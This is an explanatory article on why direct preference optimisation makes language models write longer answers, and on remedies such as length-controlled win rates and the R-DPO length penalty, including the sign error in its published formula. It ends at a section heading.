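# Length penalties and length-debiased data in direct preference optimisation

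## Why DPO lengthens answers, and how quality is measured apart from length

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model to give answers that people like better. It is used in the last stage of making a chatbot. The model first learns to predict text from a very large collection, then learns to follow instructions by imitating good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and finally learns from comparisons, in which a person or another model has picked the better of two answers to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO as a simpler way to carry out this last stage. By early 2024, nine of the top ten models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, had been trained with it, according to *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues,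 2024).

DPO is known to make models write longer answers, often much longer, and the extra text does not reliably make the answers better. Long answers take more compute to generate and more time to read. They also bias evaluation, because the judges who compare models tend to prefer longer answers. Researchers have tried four main remedies: adding a length penalty to the training loss, scoring both answers in a pair on the same number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), selecting training pairs whose answers are about equally long, and training on instructions that state a word limit. To understand what each remedy fixes, we need the loss itself and a measure of quality that length does not distort.

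### The loss and the implicit reward

DPO trains on preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ (the "winner") and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the "loser"). The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses such pairs to fit a separate reward model, which gives any answer a score $r(x,y)$. It then trains the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

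Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The KL divergence measures how much the probabilities the two models give to answers differ, and beta ($\beta$) sets how strongly that difference is penalised.

Rafailov and colleagues saw that the reinforcement learning was unnecessary. The maximisation has an exact solution, already known in the literature: take each answer's probability under the reference model, multiply it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and divide by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Let $s(y)$ be an answer's log-ratio, the log of the trained model's probability for it divided by the reference model's:

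$$s(y) = \log\big[\,\pi_\theta(y|x) \,\big/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\big].$$

Solving for the reward then gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\, s(y) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

So one can read the reward off the model's own probabilities, apart from $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every possible answer and far too expensive to compute. Fortunately it drops out. The Bradley-Terry model, the standard model of paired comparisons, puts the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Both answers have the same prompt and therefore the same $Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. What remains is the DPO loss:

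$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta)\big], \qquad \Delta = \beta\, s(y_w) - \beta\, s(y_l).$$

DPO in effect scores each answer by its implicit reward, which is beta times the answer's log-ratio, and $\Delta$ is the difference between the two answers' scores.

A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The log of a product is a sum, so the answer's log-ratio is a sum as well:

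$$s(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

If the reference model gives some token a probability of 0.20 and the trained model gives it 0.25, that token adds $\log 1.25 = 0.22$ to the score. If the probability instead falls from 0.25 to 0.20, the token lowers the score by 0.22.

The gradient of the loss shows what training does with a pair:

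$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\Delta)\,\nabla_\theta\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

A training step makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the weight $\sigma(-\Delta)$ scales the pair's effect on the update. Suppose beta is 0.1, the chosen answer has 80 tokens with an average log-ratio of 0.10 per token, and the rejected answer has 76 tokens with an average of −0.05. The sums are 8.0 and −3.8, the implicit rewards are 0.80 and −0.38, and the gap $\Delta$ is 1.18. The weight is then $\sigma(-1.18)$, or about 0.24. This is about half the weight the pair had at the start of training, when the trained model and the reference model were identical, every log-ratio was zero, and every pair had a weight of 0.5. If the model had scored the two answers the other way round, $\Delta$ would be −1.18 and the weight about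 0.76. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly therefore get the most weight. When Rafailov and colleagues left the weight out, the model could degenerate.

### A small lean in the data, a doubling in the answers

This loss does not explicitly reward long answers, and the preference data lean only slightly towards longer ones. Park and colleagues measured this in two public datasets. In Anthropic's helpful-harmless dialogues, people ranked an assistant's replies, and in Reddit TL;DR, they judged short summaries of Reddit posts.

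| Dataset | Answers | Mean length (tokens) | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-harmless | Chosen | 79.6 | 57 | 74.0 |
| Helpful-harmless | Rejected | 75.7 | 51 | 73.3 |
| Reddit TL;DR | Chosen | 37.9 | 36 | 13.9 |
| Reddit TL;DR | Rejected | 35.2 | 34 | 13.4 |

The chosen answers are about 5% longer on average in the dialogues and about 8% longer in the summaries. The difference in the dialogues is only about a twentieth of a standard deviation in length.

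Park and colleagues then trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on each dataset with ordinary DPO, and sampled 256 answers to held-out prompts. The answers were about twice as long on average as those in the data, and many were longer than almost anything in the training data. Lower values of beta, which let the model move further from the reference model, gave longer answers. In a dialogue run with beta at 0.1, the answers grew to almost twice the length of the starting model's within the first tenth of a pass through the data.

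A model that only imitated the chosen dialogue answers would write about 80 tokens. DPO's loss instead compares two answers and moves the model towards one and away from the other, and no term in it sets a length at which to stop. If the chosen answers are slightly but consistently longer, training can in principle push the model to write answers much longer than any in the data, limited only by beta. Researchers disagree about whether this is the whole explanation.

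Researchers have proposed two causes. The first is biased data, in which chosen answers are longer on average, so the model learns to use length as an easy proxy for quality. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes the second, which is that the score is a sum over tokens, so a longer answer has more terms and can produce a larger reward gap through length alone. The two causes are compatible, but the first suggests changing the choice of pairs and the second suggests changing the loss. Park and colleagues complicate the data explanation with their finding that the implicit reward correlates strongly with length on answers the model writes itself but hardly at all on the training answers.

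The Pythia experiments are now old and small, but *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference training, still lists length growth among the standard failures of DPO.

### Why a raw win rate cannot settle the matter

If a DPO model writes answers twice as long as its predecessor's and wins 60% of comparisons against it, the longer answers may contain more of what the reader wanted, or the judge may just like long answers. The raw win rate, the share of comparisons a model wins against a fixed opponent, is 60% in either case, so collecting more comparisons will not show which explanation is right.

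The judge's preference for longer answers has been measured. AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark for chat models, compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed opponent and has a GPT-4 model pick the better one. Its maintainers checked the judges against human crowd-workers and published the results on the *AlpacaEval* page of PyPI, the public index of Python software. Where one answer was more than 30 characters longer than the other, the benchmark's original GPT-4 judge preferred the longer one 68% of the time, and the humans did so 64% of the time. A rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with the majority of human annotators in 62.2% of cases, almost as often as a single human annotator did (65.7%).

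So using people instead of the machine does not obviously solve the problem. The maintainers suspect that the human figure reflects their annotation set-up more than what people really want, since crowd-workers often put style ahead of factual accuracy. They may be right, but the numbers alone are not enough evidence to confirm it.

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo while changing only the prompt. The model was also the benchmark's fixed opponent, so its baseline win rate was exactly 50%. When asked to answer with as much detail as possible, it won 64.3% of the time. When asked to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information, it won 22.9%. One sentence in the prompt could therefore raise the raw win rate by fourteen points, and any training method that lengthens answers can get some of the same gain.

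Some of the improvement from longer answers is real, however, because a terse answer can leave out something the user needed. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits the win rate into a part that does not depend on length, such as correctness and consistency, and a part that does, called information mass, which is the amount of information in the answer. On this account, long answers win largely because they contain more information. Whether the reader wants that extra information depends on the prompt.

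### The length-controlled win rate, step by step

The length-controlled (LC) win rate is the usual way to address this problem, and most of the later evidence on DPO and length relies on it. Dubois and colleagues designed it to estimate what the judge would have preferred if the model's answers had been as long as the opponent's.

The length-controlled win rate starts from the same judgments as the raw win rate. In AlpacaEval 2, the current version, GPT-4 Turbo is both the opponent $b$ and the judge. For each instruction $x$, the judge is given the evaluated model's answer $z_m$ and the opponent's answer $z_b$ in random order, and returns a probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities over the 805 instructions, times 100.

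The next step is to fit a logistic regression that predicts the verdicts from three things:

$$q = \text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\tfrac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}(\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b))}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big).$$

The model term is a constant that measures how good the evaluated model is compared with the opponent. In the length term, $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly the verdicts depend on the difference in length. The tanh function flattens this effect, so being somewhat longer than the opponent's answer matters a lot, but adding more length to an already very long answer changes almost nothing. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the opponent than others. Dubois and colleagues estimated these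 difficulties $\gamma_x$ once, across all models on the leaderboard, and fitted the remaining coefficients separately for each model, so a new entry does not change the other models' scores.

Then they delete the length term and predict again:

$$\text{winrate}^{\text{LC}} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{logistic}\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big].$$

A hypothetical example shows how much length can change the win rate. The instruction term is omitted, the model is a little worse than its opponent ($\theta_m - \theta_b = -0.4$), $\phi$ is 0.8, and every answer is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's. Since $\tanh(1) = 0.76$, the length term adds 0.61, and the raw win rate is $\text{logistic}(0.21)$, or 55%. Without the length term, it is $\text{logistic}(-0.4)$, or 40%, so the model would lose to its opponent if their answers were equally long.

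The real leaderboard of March 2024 has cases nearly as extreme. The company Snorkel used DPO to train a version of the open model Mistral, and its entry used the best of 16 sampled answers. The entry's raw win rate was 34.9%, more than double the 15.8% of the June 2023 version of GPT-4, but its answers were also more than twice as long. With length controlled, Snorkel's entry scored 30.0% and GPT-4 scored 30.2%.

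Dubois and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the correction works. When they repeated the prompt experiment, GPT-4 Turbo's corrected score ranged only from 41.9% with the concise prompt to 51.6% with the detailed one, while its raw win rate had ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. The correction also brought the ranking of models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two anonymous models' answers. The rank correlation over 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but this result is a bit less solid than it looks because the difference between the correlations has a p-value of 0.07.

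The correction also assumes, as its designers acknowledge, that one wants to compare the models as if their answers were equally long. If a model writes more because the question calls for more, the correction can attribute part of its real advantage to length and remove it. The opposite error is also possible. The regression estimates $\phi$ from how length differences vary across instructions. If a model's answers are longer than the opponent's by much the same amount everywhere, the length term is nearly constant and hard to separate from the model term. Dubois and colleagues put a weak penalty on $\phi$ to make the score harder to manipulate by cutting bad answers short, and in such a case that penalty attributes more of the advantage to the model. A DPO model that pads every answer alike might therefore keep some of the advantage it gains from padding. Real answers vary in length from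 one instruction to the next, so this is a matter of degree. The LC win rate is still much better evidence than the raw one, but it is a regression estimate, and small differences in it do not deserve much weight.

Chatbot Arena later applied the same idea to human votes. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the site, added the difference in answer length to the regression that produces its scores, along with counts of headers, bold text and lists.

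Studies measure length in different units, so their figures are not always directly comparable. AlpacaEval reports characters. Chatbot Arena uses tokens, as do Park and colleagues and many others, while some papers use words. An English token is very roughly four characters, so GPT-4 Turbo's average of 2,049 characters on the AlpacaEval leaderboard is about 500 tokens. Even token counts are only loosely comparable between models, because different models split text into tokens differently. Percentage changes in length are easier to compare across papers than absolute lengths.

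### Whether chat models still write too much

Newer models were still padding their answers at the end of 2025. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) introduced YapBench, a benchmark that avoids the problem of judging quality by using only prompts for which a short answer is plainly enough. Its 304 prompts include 60 that are empty of content or too vague to act on, 126 factual questions with one short answer, and 118 requests for a single line of code. For each prompt, they wrote the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient. A model's score on the prompt is the number of characters it writes beyond the length of that answer. They take the median score for each of the three groups and average the three medians.

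Across 76 model entries, the average excess ranged from 23 characters for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model that did best, to 1,427 for GLM-4.5, which came last. GPT-5.2 had 87, Claude Opus 4.5 had 97, Gemini 3 Pro had 226 and DeepSeek V3.2 had 426. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only "Jupiter", while Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 also gave the planet's diameter and mass, with bullet points.

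The averages hide large differences between types of prompt. GPT-5 wrote a median of only 8.5 surplus characters on factual questions, but 272.5 on vague or empty prompts, where a brief request for clarification would have been enough. Other models answered vague prompts fairly briefly but surrounded one-line commands with lengthy explanation.

Borisov and colleagues also plotted the scores of 57 models against their release dates and found a slight upward trend, with a correlation of 0.21. Chance could easily produce a correlation that weak among 57 models, so it does not show that models are getting wordier, though it does count against the idea that the problem was fading by itself as models improved. The benchmark does not cover models released during 2026, and it cannot show whether DPO caused the surplus text, because it compares finished products trained in many different ways.

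## Adding a length penalty to the DPO loss

Ordinary DPO has no term for answer length. Park and colleagues added one in length-regularised DPO (R-DPO), which penalises every token of an answer by a fixed amount. The added term depends only on the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, so the method needs no new data, no extra model and almost no extra compute. The sign of the term is easy to get wrong, and several papers have printed it reversed.

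### From the penalised objective to the loss

Park and colleagues start from the same objective as RLHF and DPO, but subtract alpha ($\alpha$) for each of the answer's $|y|$ tokens:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha|y|\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The reward $r$ still explains people's choices between answers. The designer adds the per-token penalty, which the people who compared the answers knew nothing about. The sign of the final term depends on keeping the reward and the penalty separate.

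Since $r(x,y) - \alpha|y|$ is just another reward, the exact solution for ordinary DPO still applies, with the new reward in place of the old one:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y) - \alpha|y|}{\beta}\Big).$$

To show that $\pi^*$ is optimal, we can write the objective for a single prompt as $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi_\theta$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models agree, so the maximum is at $\pi_\theta = \pi^*$.

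Now take the log of the solution and multiply by beta:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} = r(x,y) - \alpha|y| - \beta \log Z(x).$$

Solving for $r$ moves both subtracted terms to the other side, where they become positive:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \alpha|y| + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last step is the same as in ordinary DPO: put this reward into the Bradley-Terry model, with the model in training in the place of $\pi^*$. The $Z(x)$ terms cancel as before, but the length terms do not unless the answers are equally long. With $\Delta$ again standing for the difference between the two implicit rewards, the loss is

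$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\Delta + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\Big].$$

### Why a plus sign penalises length

The length penalty adds a positive term when the chosen answer is longer because the loss trains the model to fit preferences that people have already expressed, rather than scoring the model's own answers. The length term accounts for part of the preference, which leaves less for the model to account for.

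Suppose 73% of readers prefer the chosen answer, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1 in the Bradley-Terry model. In ordinary DPO, the whole gap has to come from the model's log-ratios, so $\Delta$ should end up at 1. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and a chosen answer 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, the length term adds 0.5, so $\Delta$ only has to reach 0.5. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens shorter, the length term is −0.5 and $\Delta$ has to reach 1.5. The model therefore learns a weaker preference for the chosen answer when it is longer than the rejected one, and a stronger preference when it is shorter. The length term is used only in training, so the model later writes answers using its own probabilities alone.

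Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) explain the term in much the same way in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*. They use the penalty in iterative DPO, which samples new pairs from the latest model in each round, and write the loss with a plus sign.

The length-controlled win rate works similarly, with a length term that is used in fitting and left out of the prediction. But Dubois and colleagues estimate their length coefficient from the verdicts, whereas alpha is set by hand.

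The formula for $\pi^*$ also gives the size of the effect at the optimum. Compared with ordinary DPO, each extra token multiplies an answer's relative probability by $\exp(-\alpha/\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, that is $\exp(-0.1)$, or about 0.90. This factor compounds with each token, so if two answers have the same reward and the same probability under the reference model, the one that is 50 tokens longer ends up about 150 times less likely.

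The effect is much weaker in real training. Park and colleagues' penalised models still wrote slightly longer answers than the models they started from. The formula describes a model that has fitted the loss perfectly on every possible answer, while real training makes only a pass or two through a limited set of pairs. The formula is therefore useful for predicting the direction of the effect and how alpha and beta interact, but it predicts answer length poorly.

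### What the penalty does to a training pair

The lengths of the two answers in a pair are fixed numbers, so the length term has no gradient of its own. It affects training only through the weight on the pair:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(-\Delta - \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The length penalty changes how much each pair counts in training, so Park and colleagues describe it as a learning rate for each example. A training step still makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, even when the chosen answer is much longer. The penalty does not discourage any token for coming late in an answer.

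Take beta at 0.1 and alpha at 0.01 again, at the very start of training, when every log-ratio is zero. In place of ordinary DPO's uniform 0.5, R-DPO gives these weights:

| Chosen length minus rejected length (tokens) | Length term | Weight on the pair |
|---|---|---|
| −500 | −5.0 | 0.993 |
| −50 | −0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| +50 | +0.5 | 0.38 |
| +500 | +5.0 | 0.007 |

With a difference of 50 tokens, the pair with the short winner counts about 1.6 times as much as the pair with the long winner, and the model still learns something about quality from both. With a difference of 500 tokens, the ratio is about 150 to 1, and training practically ignores the pair with the long winner, however good that answer was. The pair with the short winner, in contrast, keeps too much weight. It pushes the model away from the reference model at more than half of full strength until $\Delta$ reaches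 5, which at this beta means a difference of 50 between the two log-ratios.

Beta does not affect these starting weights, but it later determines how far the log-ratios have to move to offset the length term. The discount per token at the optimum depends on alpha divided by beta, so the same alpha can penalise length mildly at one beta and severely at another. With alpha at 0.01, an extra 50 tokens multiplies an answer's relative probability by 0.37 if beta is 0.5, and by less than 0.0001 if beta is 0.05.

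Raising beta would also shorten the answers, but it would keep the model closer to the reference model in every respect, which would also limit the improvements in quality it could learn from the preference data. Alpha penalises length without changing the rest of the reward.

The penalty barely affects a pair whose answers are about equally long. For the earlier example, with answers of 80 and 76 tokens, it lowers the weight from 0.235 to 0.228. It mainly affects pairs whose answers differ by dozens of tokens or more. Such pairs are probably common in Anthropic's dialogue data, where answer lengths vary widely.

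The objective penalises each token the model itself writes, but the loss contains only the lengths of the answers in the training pairs, which in ordinary DPO were collected beforehand. If the model starts to write answers longer than any of those, the loss doesn't account for this, and the penalty works only to the extent that what the model learned from the pairs carries over. This is a concern because Park and colleagues found the strong link between implicit reward and length in the model's own answers and not in the training data. Sampling new pairs each round, as Liu and colleagues did, narrows the gap between the lengths in the loss and those of the model's current answers.

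### Choosing alpha

Alpha is measured in reward per token. The length term shifts by 1 when the length difference changes by 1/alpha tokens, which is 100 tokens when alpha is 0.01 and 10 tokens when alpha is 0.1. A value that suits two-sentence summaries can therefore be far too strong for answers of several paragraphs.

Park and colleagues' settings follow this pattern. They used 0.005 and 0.01 for the dialogues. For the much shorter Reddit summaries, one passage of the paper gives 0.2 and 0.5, but the figures give 0.02 and 0.05. The smaller values are almost certainly right, because at 0.5 a summary only 20 tokens longer than the one it is compared with would start with a weight of about 0.00005, and training would amount to a filter on length. With the smaller values, the strongest penalty multiplied by the standard deviation of answer length is about 0.7 in both datasets, so a difference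 of one standard deviation lowers the starting weight from 0.5 to about 0.33.

This is a reasonable starting point for other data, though nobody seems to have tested it as a general rule. If answer lengths had a standard deviation of 250 tokens, it would give an alpha of about 0.003. The typical length difference within a pair is a better measure than the standard deviation, because the loss uses that difference and it can be computed before training.

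Other researchers have mostly used stronger penalties. Liu and colleagues set alpha to 0.02 for chat answers of very roughly 500 tokens, so a winner that is 100 tokens longer starts with a weight of 0.12. They left the penalty out of the first round, reasoning that the leading models on AlpacaEval already wrote answers of about 2,000 characters and that shorter answers were unnecessary. Researchers at Meta and New York University, in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), tried alpha values of 0.01 and 0.1 with beta at 0.1.

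In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) ran R-DPO as a baseline for their own method, which scores an answer by its average log-probability per token. They searched over alpha values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. Even the smallest of these is five times Park and colleagues' highest setting in the main dialogue experiments. If the lengths were raw token counts, an alpha of 1.0 would settle almost every pair on length alone, and a winner ten tokens longer than the loser would have practically no weight. A search over 0.001 to 0.05 would have been a fairer test on chat data. *AlphaDPO* (2024), which presents another variant of DPO, lists the same four values for its R-DPO baseline.

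Alpha can also be seen as an estimate of the annotators' bias toward length. Suppose they compare two equally good answers, one of them 100 tokens longer, and pick the longer one 73% of the time. The reward that explains their choices then includes 0.01 per token for length alone, which an alpha of 0.01 cancels exactly. A smaller alpha leaves some of the bias in place, and a larger one biases the model toward shorter answers. The right value is hard to find from the preference data because longer answers also tend to contain more information, and researchers cannot tell from the votes alone how much of the preference for them is bias. They therefore try several values and compare the resulting models.

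### The sign error

The first version of Park and colleagues' paper, from March 2024, has the wrong sign in two equations. The penalised objective and its solution are correct, but equation 8, which solves for the reward, keeps the minus sign on $\alpha|y|$ after moving the term to the other side. The loss in equation 9 therefore subtracts $\alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)$ inside the sigmoid. This contradicts the accompanying text, which correctly describes the loss as giving more weight to pairs whose chosen answer is shorter. The second version, from September 2024, has the plus sign.

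Anyone who implements the minus sign with a positive alpha will train a model to prefer long answers. Running the derivation backwards shows that this loss belongs to an objective with $+\alpha|y|$ in place of $-\alpha|y|$:

$$\pi^*_{\text{wrong}}(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y) + \alpha|y|}{\beta}\Big).$$

In the running example, each extra token then multiplies an answer's relative probability by about 1.11 instead of the intended 0.90. The starting weights also swap, so a winner that is 50 tokens longer gets 0.62 and one that is 50 tokens shorter gets 0.38. This makes the original problem worse.

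The minus sign requires a long winner to beat the losing answer by a larger margin, which the model achieves by raising the long answer's probability further. The mistake is easy to make because a larger margin sounds like a stricter test for long answers. SimPO (Meng et al.) deliberately uses a margin of this kind, subtracting a constant from the reward gap so that training separates the two answers more firmly. If the margin grows with the winner's length, training pushes hardest on long winners.

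The wrong R-DPO formula has spread to other papers. Meng and colleagues printed it with a minus sign in the first version of their paper and corrected it to a plus sign in a later one. *AlphaDPO* has the minus sign and the same search ranges for alpha and beta, so the formula was probably copied along with the ranges. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) also print the minus sign in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey they were still revising in 2026. They add that the penalty increases the gradient when the preferred answer is longer, which is true of the formula they print but the opposite of what R-DPO should do.

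A paper's formula does not show which sign the code used. The Meta and New York University researchers report in a footnote of *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* that they had to reverse the sign when they ran R-DPO as a baseline. Others may have done the same without mentioning it, or may have used working code from someone else. But if a team used the wrong sign, its "length-regularised" baseline would write longer answers than ordinary DPO and would probably do badly on any length-controlled measure, which would make the team's new method look better by comparison.

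Two quick checks can show whether the length term has the correct sign. The first is that answers should get shorter when alpha goes up and beta stays the same. If a paper reports lengths for only one value of alpha, its R-DPO answers should at least be shorter than those from ordinary DPO with the same beta. The second check requires access to the code, and consists of computing the loss before training starts for a single pair whose winner is 50 tokens longer. Ordinary DPO gives $\log 2$, or 0.69. With alpha at 0.01, R-DPO gives 0.47 if the sign is correct and 0.97 if it is reversed.

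### Length as one objective among several

R-DPO is a special case of an earlier method, multi-objective DPO (MODPO), which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*. MODPO trains a model on several goals at once, such as being helpful and harmless. Each goal has its own reward, and the model learns to maximise a weighted sum of these rewards while staying close to the reference model.

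With two goals, let $r_1$ be the reward behind the preference pairs, $r_2$ the other reward, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ their weights, which add up to one. Zhou and colleagues solve for the best model under the combined reward $w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2$, rearrange for $r_1$, and substitute it into the Bradley-Terry model. The probability that people prefer the chosen answer becomes

$$\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{w_1}\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big) - \frac{w_2}{w_1}\big(r_2(x,y_w) - r_2(x,y_l)\big)\Big).$$

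This general formula does have a minus sign. The model gets less of a push towards a chosen answer that is already ahead on the second goal, because the preference pairs should teach it only about the first. To penalise length, set $r_2 = -|y|$, so that every token lowers the second reward by 1. The two minus signs combine into a plus:

$$\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{w_1}\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big) + \frac{w_2}{w_1}\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\Big).$$

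This is R-DPO with alpha equal to $w_2/w_1$ and $\beta/w_1$ in place of beta. An alpha of 0.01 puts about 1% of the weight on brevity and 99% on the preferences. The formula was available months before Park and colleagues' paper, and it independently confirms the plus sign. Liu and Zhou, who had led the work on MODPO, presented their own length penalty as an application of it.

MODPO generally needs a trained model to supply the second reward, but if the second goal is length, a program can count it. Zhou and colleagues train a series of models with different weights on the two goals and look for those that no other model beats on both. Tuning alpha in R-DPO likewise gives a series of models with different trade-offs between length and quality. Each value of alpha needs its own training run, and a user who wants a longer or shorter answer cannot adjust alpha after training.

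### One price for every question

R-DPO mainly assumes that every token should carry the same penalty, whatever the question requires. It penalises a token in a proof step as much as one in a polite closing sentence.

The method can still allow long answers where they are useful, because it compares an answer only with other answers to the same prompt. A longer answer is favoured if its extra tokens raise the reward by more than the penalty. With alpha at 0.01, the penalty for an additional 200 tokens is 2 units of reward, which is offset if at least 88% of readers prefer the longer version. More than 88% would probably prefer a recipe that gives the oven temperature to one that leaves it out, but far fewer would prefer a greeting with 200 tokens of padding.

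A length penalty can make the objective favour an answer that most readers like less. Suppose the extra 200 tokens contain a worked example, and 75% of readers prefer the answer that includes it. That preference is worth 1.1 in reward, less than the length penalty of 2, so the penalised objective favours the shorter answer. A smaller alpha would keep the example, but it would also keep more padding in answers to other questions. A single alpha can keep useful detail and remove padding only if the detail is always worth more per token than the padding, with enough of a gap to set alpha between them.

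*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* objects that methods of this kind assume there is a best length for the model to learn, when the right length often depends on things the prompt leaves out, such as whether the reader is on a phone. It proposes stating a word limit in the prompt and training the model to obey it. R-DPO does not aim for any particular length, but the objection is still fair because R-DPO applies the same fixed trade-off between length and quality to every reader.

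Liu and colleagues point to a different weakness, which is that length is not the same as verbosity, since an answer of any length can be dense or wordy. They suggest training a reward model to recognise verbosity and using its score instead of the token count, which the MODPO formula allows. Park and colleagues' derivation would also work for any other penalty computed from an answer, such as one that starts only above a certain length. Someone would first have to decide what counts as verbose or where to set the threshold.

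## What the length penalty did in experiments

Park and colleagues tested R-DPO on Anthropic's dialogues and the Reddit summaries, the two datasets in which they had measured the bias towards longer answers. They trained Pythia 2.8B with one epoch of supervised fine-tuning, followed by one epoch of DPO. At each of three beta values (0.05, 0.1 and 0.5), they trained one model without the penalty and two with it. Each model then answered 256 held-out prompts, with answers of up to 512 tokens. GPT-4 saw each answer and the human-preferred answer from the dataset in random order, and picked the more helpful reply or the better summary.

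The resulting win rates are raw ones, with no correction for GPT-4's preference for longer text.

### Shorter answers at about the same win rate

At any given beta, the penalty made the answers much shorter. The win rate rose slightly on the dialogues and fell slightly on the summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. The penalty also eliminated the very long answers, whose lengths were far outside the range of the training data.

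With only 256 prompts, though, "not significant" is a weak result. A win rate near 50% has a 90% margin of error of about 5 points, and the difference between two such rates has a margin of about 7, so the experiment could easily have missed a real loss of four or five points. But GPT-4 tends to prefer longer answers, so a model that keeps its win rate with much shorter answers has probably improved a little in other respects.

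In one sample dialogue in the appendix, a user asks whether anyone can drive a U-Haul, a rental removal truck. The fine-tuned model answered "No." The DPO model discussed gas stations, a driver's manual on Amazon and the amount of plastic packaging in the world. The R-DPO model said in two sentences that a renter needs a driver's licence and at least 2.5 years of driving experience. Its answer is much easier to read than the DPO model's, though the 2.5-year rule looks made up. Park and colleagues picked their samples because GPT-4 preferred the R-DPO answer, but not the other two, to the dataset's, so the samples don't show how often this happens.

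A smaller test used Phi-2, a Microsoft model of about the same size, and UltraFeedback, a collection of 64,000 prompts with answers written by language models and ranked by GPT. The average answer had 252 tokens before DPO, 276 after ordinary DPO, and 269 after DPO with alpha at 0.05. The penalty had little to remove because ordinary DPO had added only 24 tokens. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers in two-turn conversations, the model scored 6.50 out of 10 with the penalty and 6.48 without it.

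### What the 15 to 20% gains compare

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of up to 20% in win rates "when controlling for length". This figure comes from comparing penalised models with unpenalised models that wrote equally long answers, so it does not show that adding the penalty makes DPO 20% better. Park and colleagues used penalised models with beta at 0.05 and 0.1, and unpenalised models with beta at 0.5. The penalised models' win rates were higher by close to 20% on the dialogues and close to 15% on the summaries, and these differences were significant.

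Since a high beta also limits what the model learns about quality, the comparison shows that a low beta with a length penalty is a better way to reach a given length than a high beta alone. The KL divergences support this, because the penalised models had moved significantly further from the reference model than equally brief models with a beta of 0.5, so they must have changed in ways other than length.

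This finding is useful, but most people considering the penalty already have a DPO model with a low beta. Compared with that model, they can expect shorter answers and about the same win rate. "Controlling for length" here means only that the average lengths matched, and does not refer to the LC win rate.

### Two passes through the data

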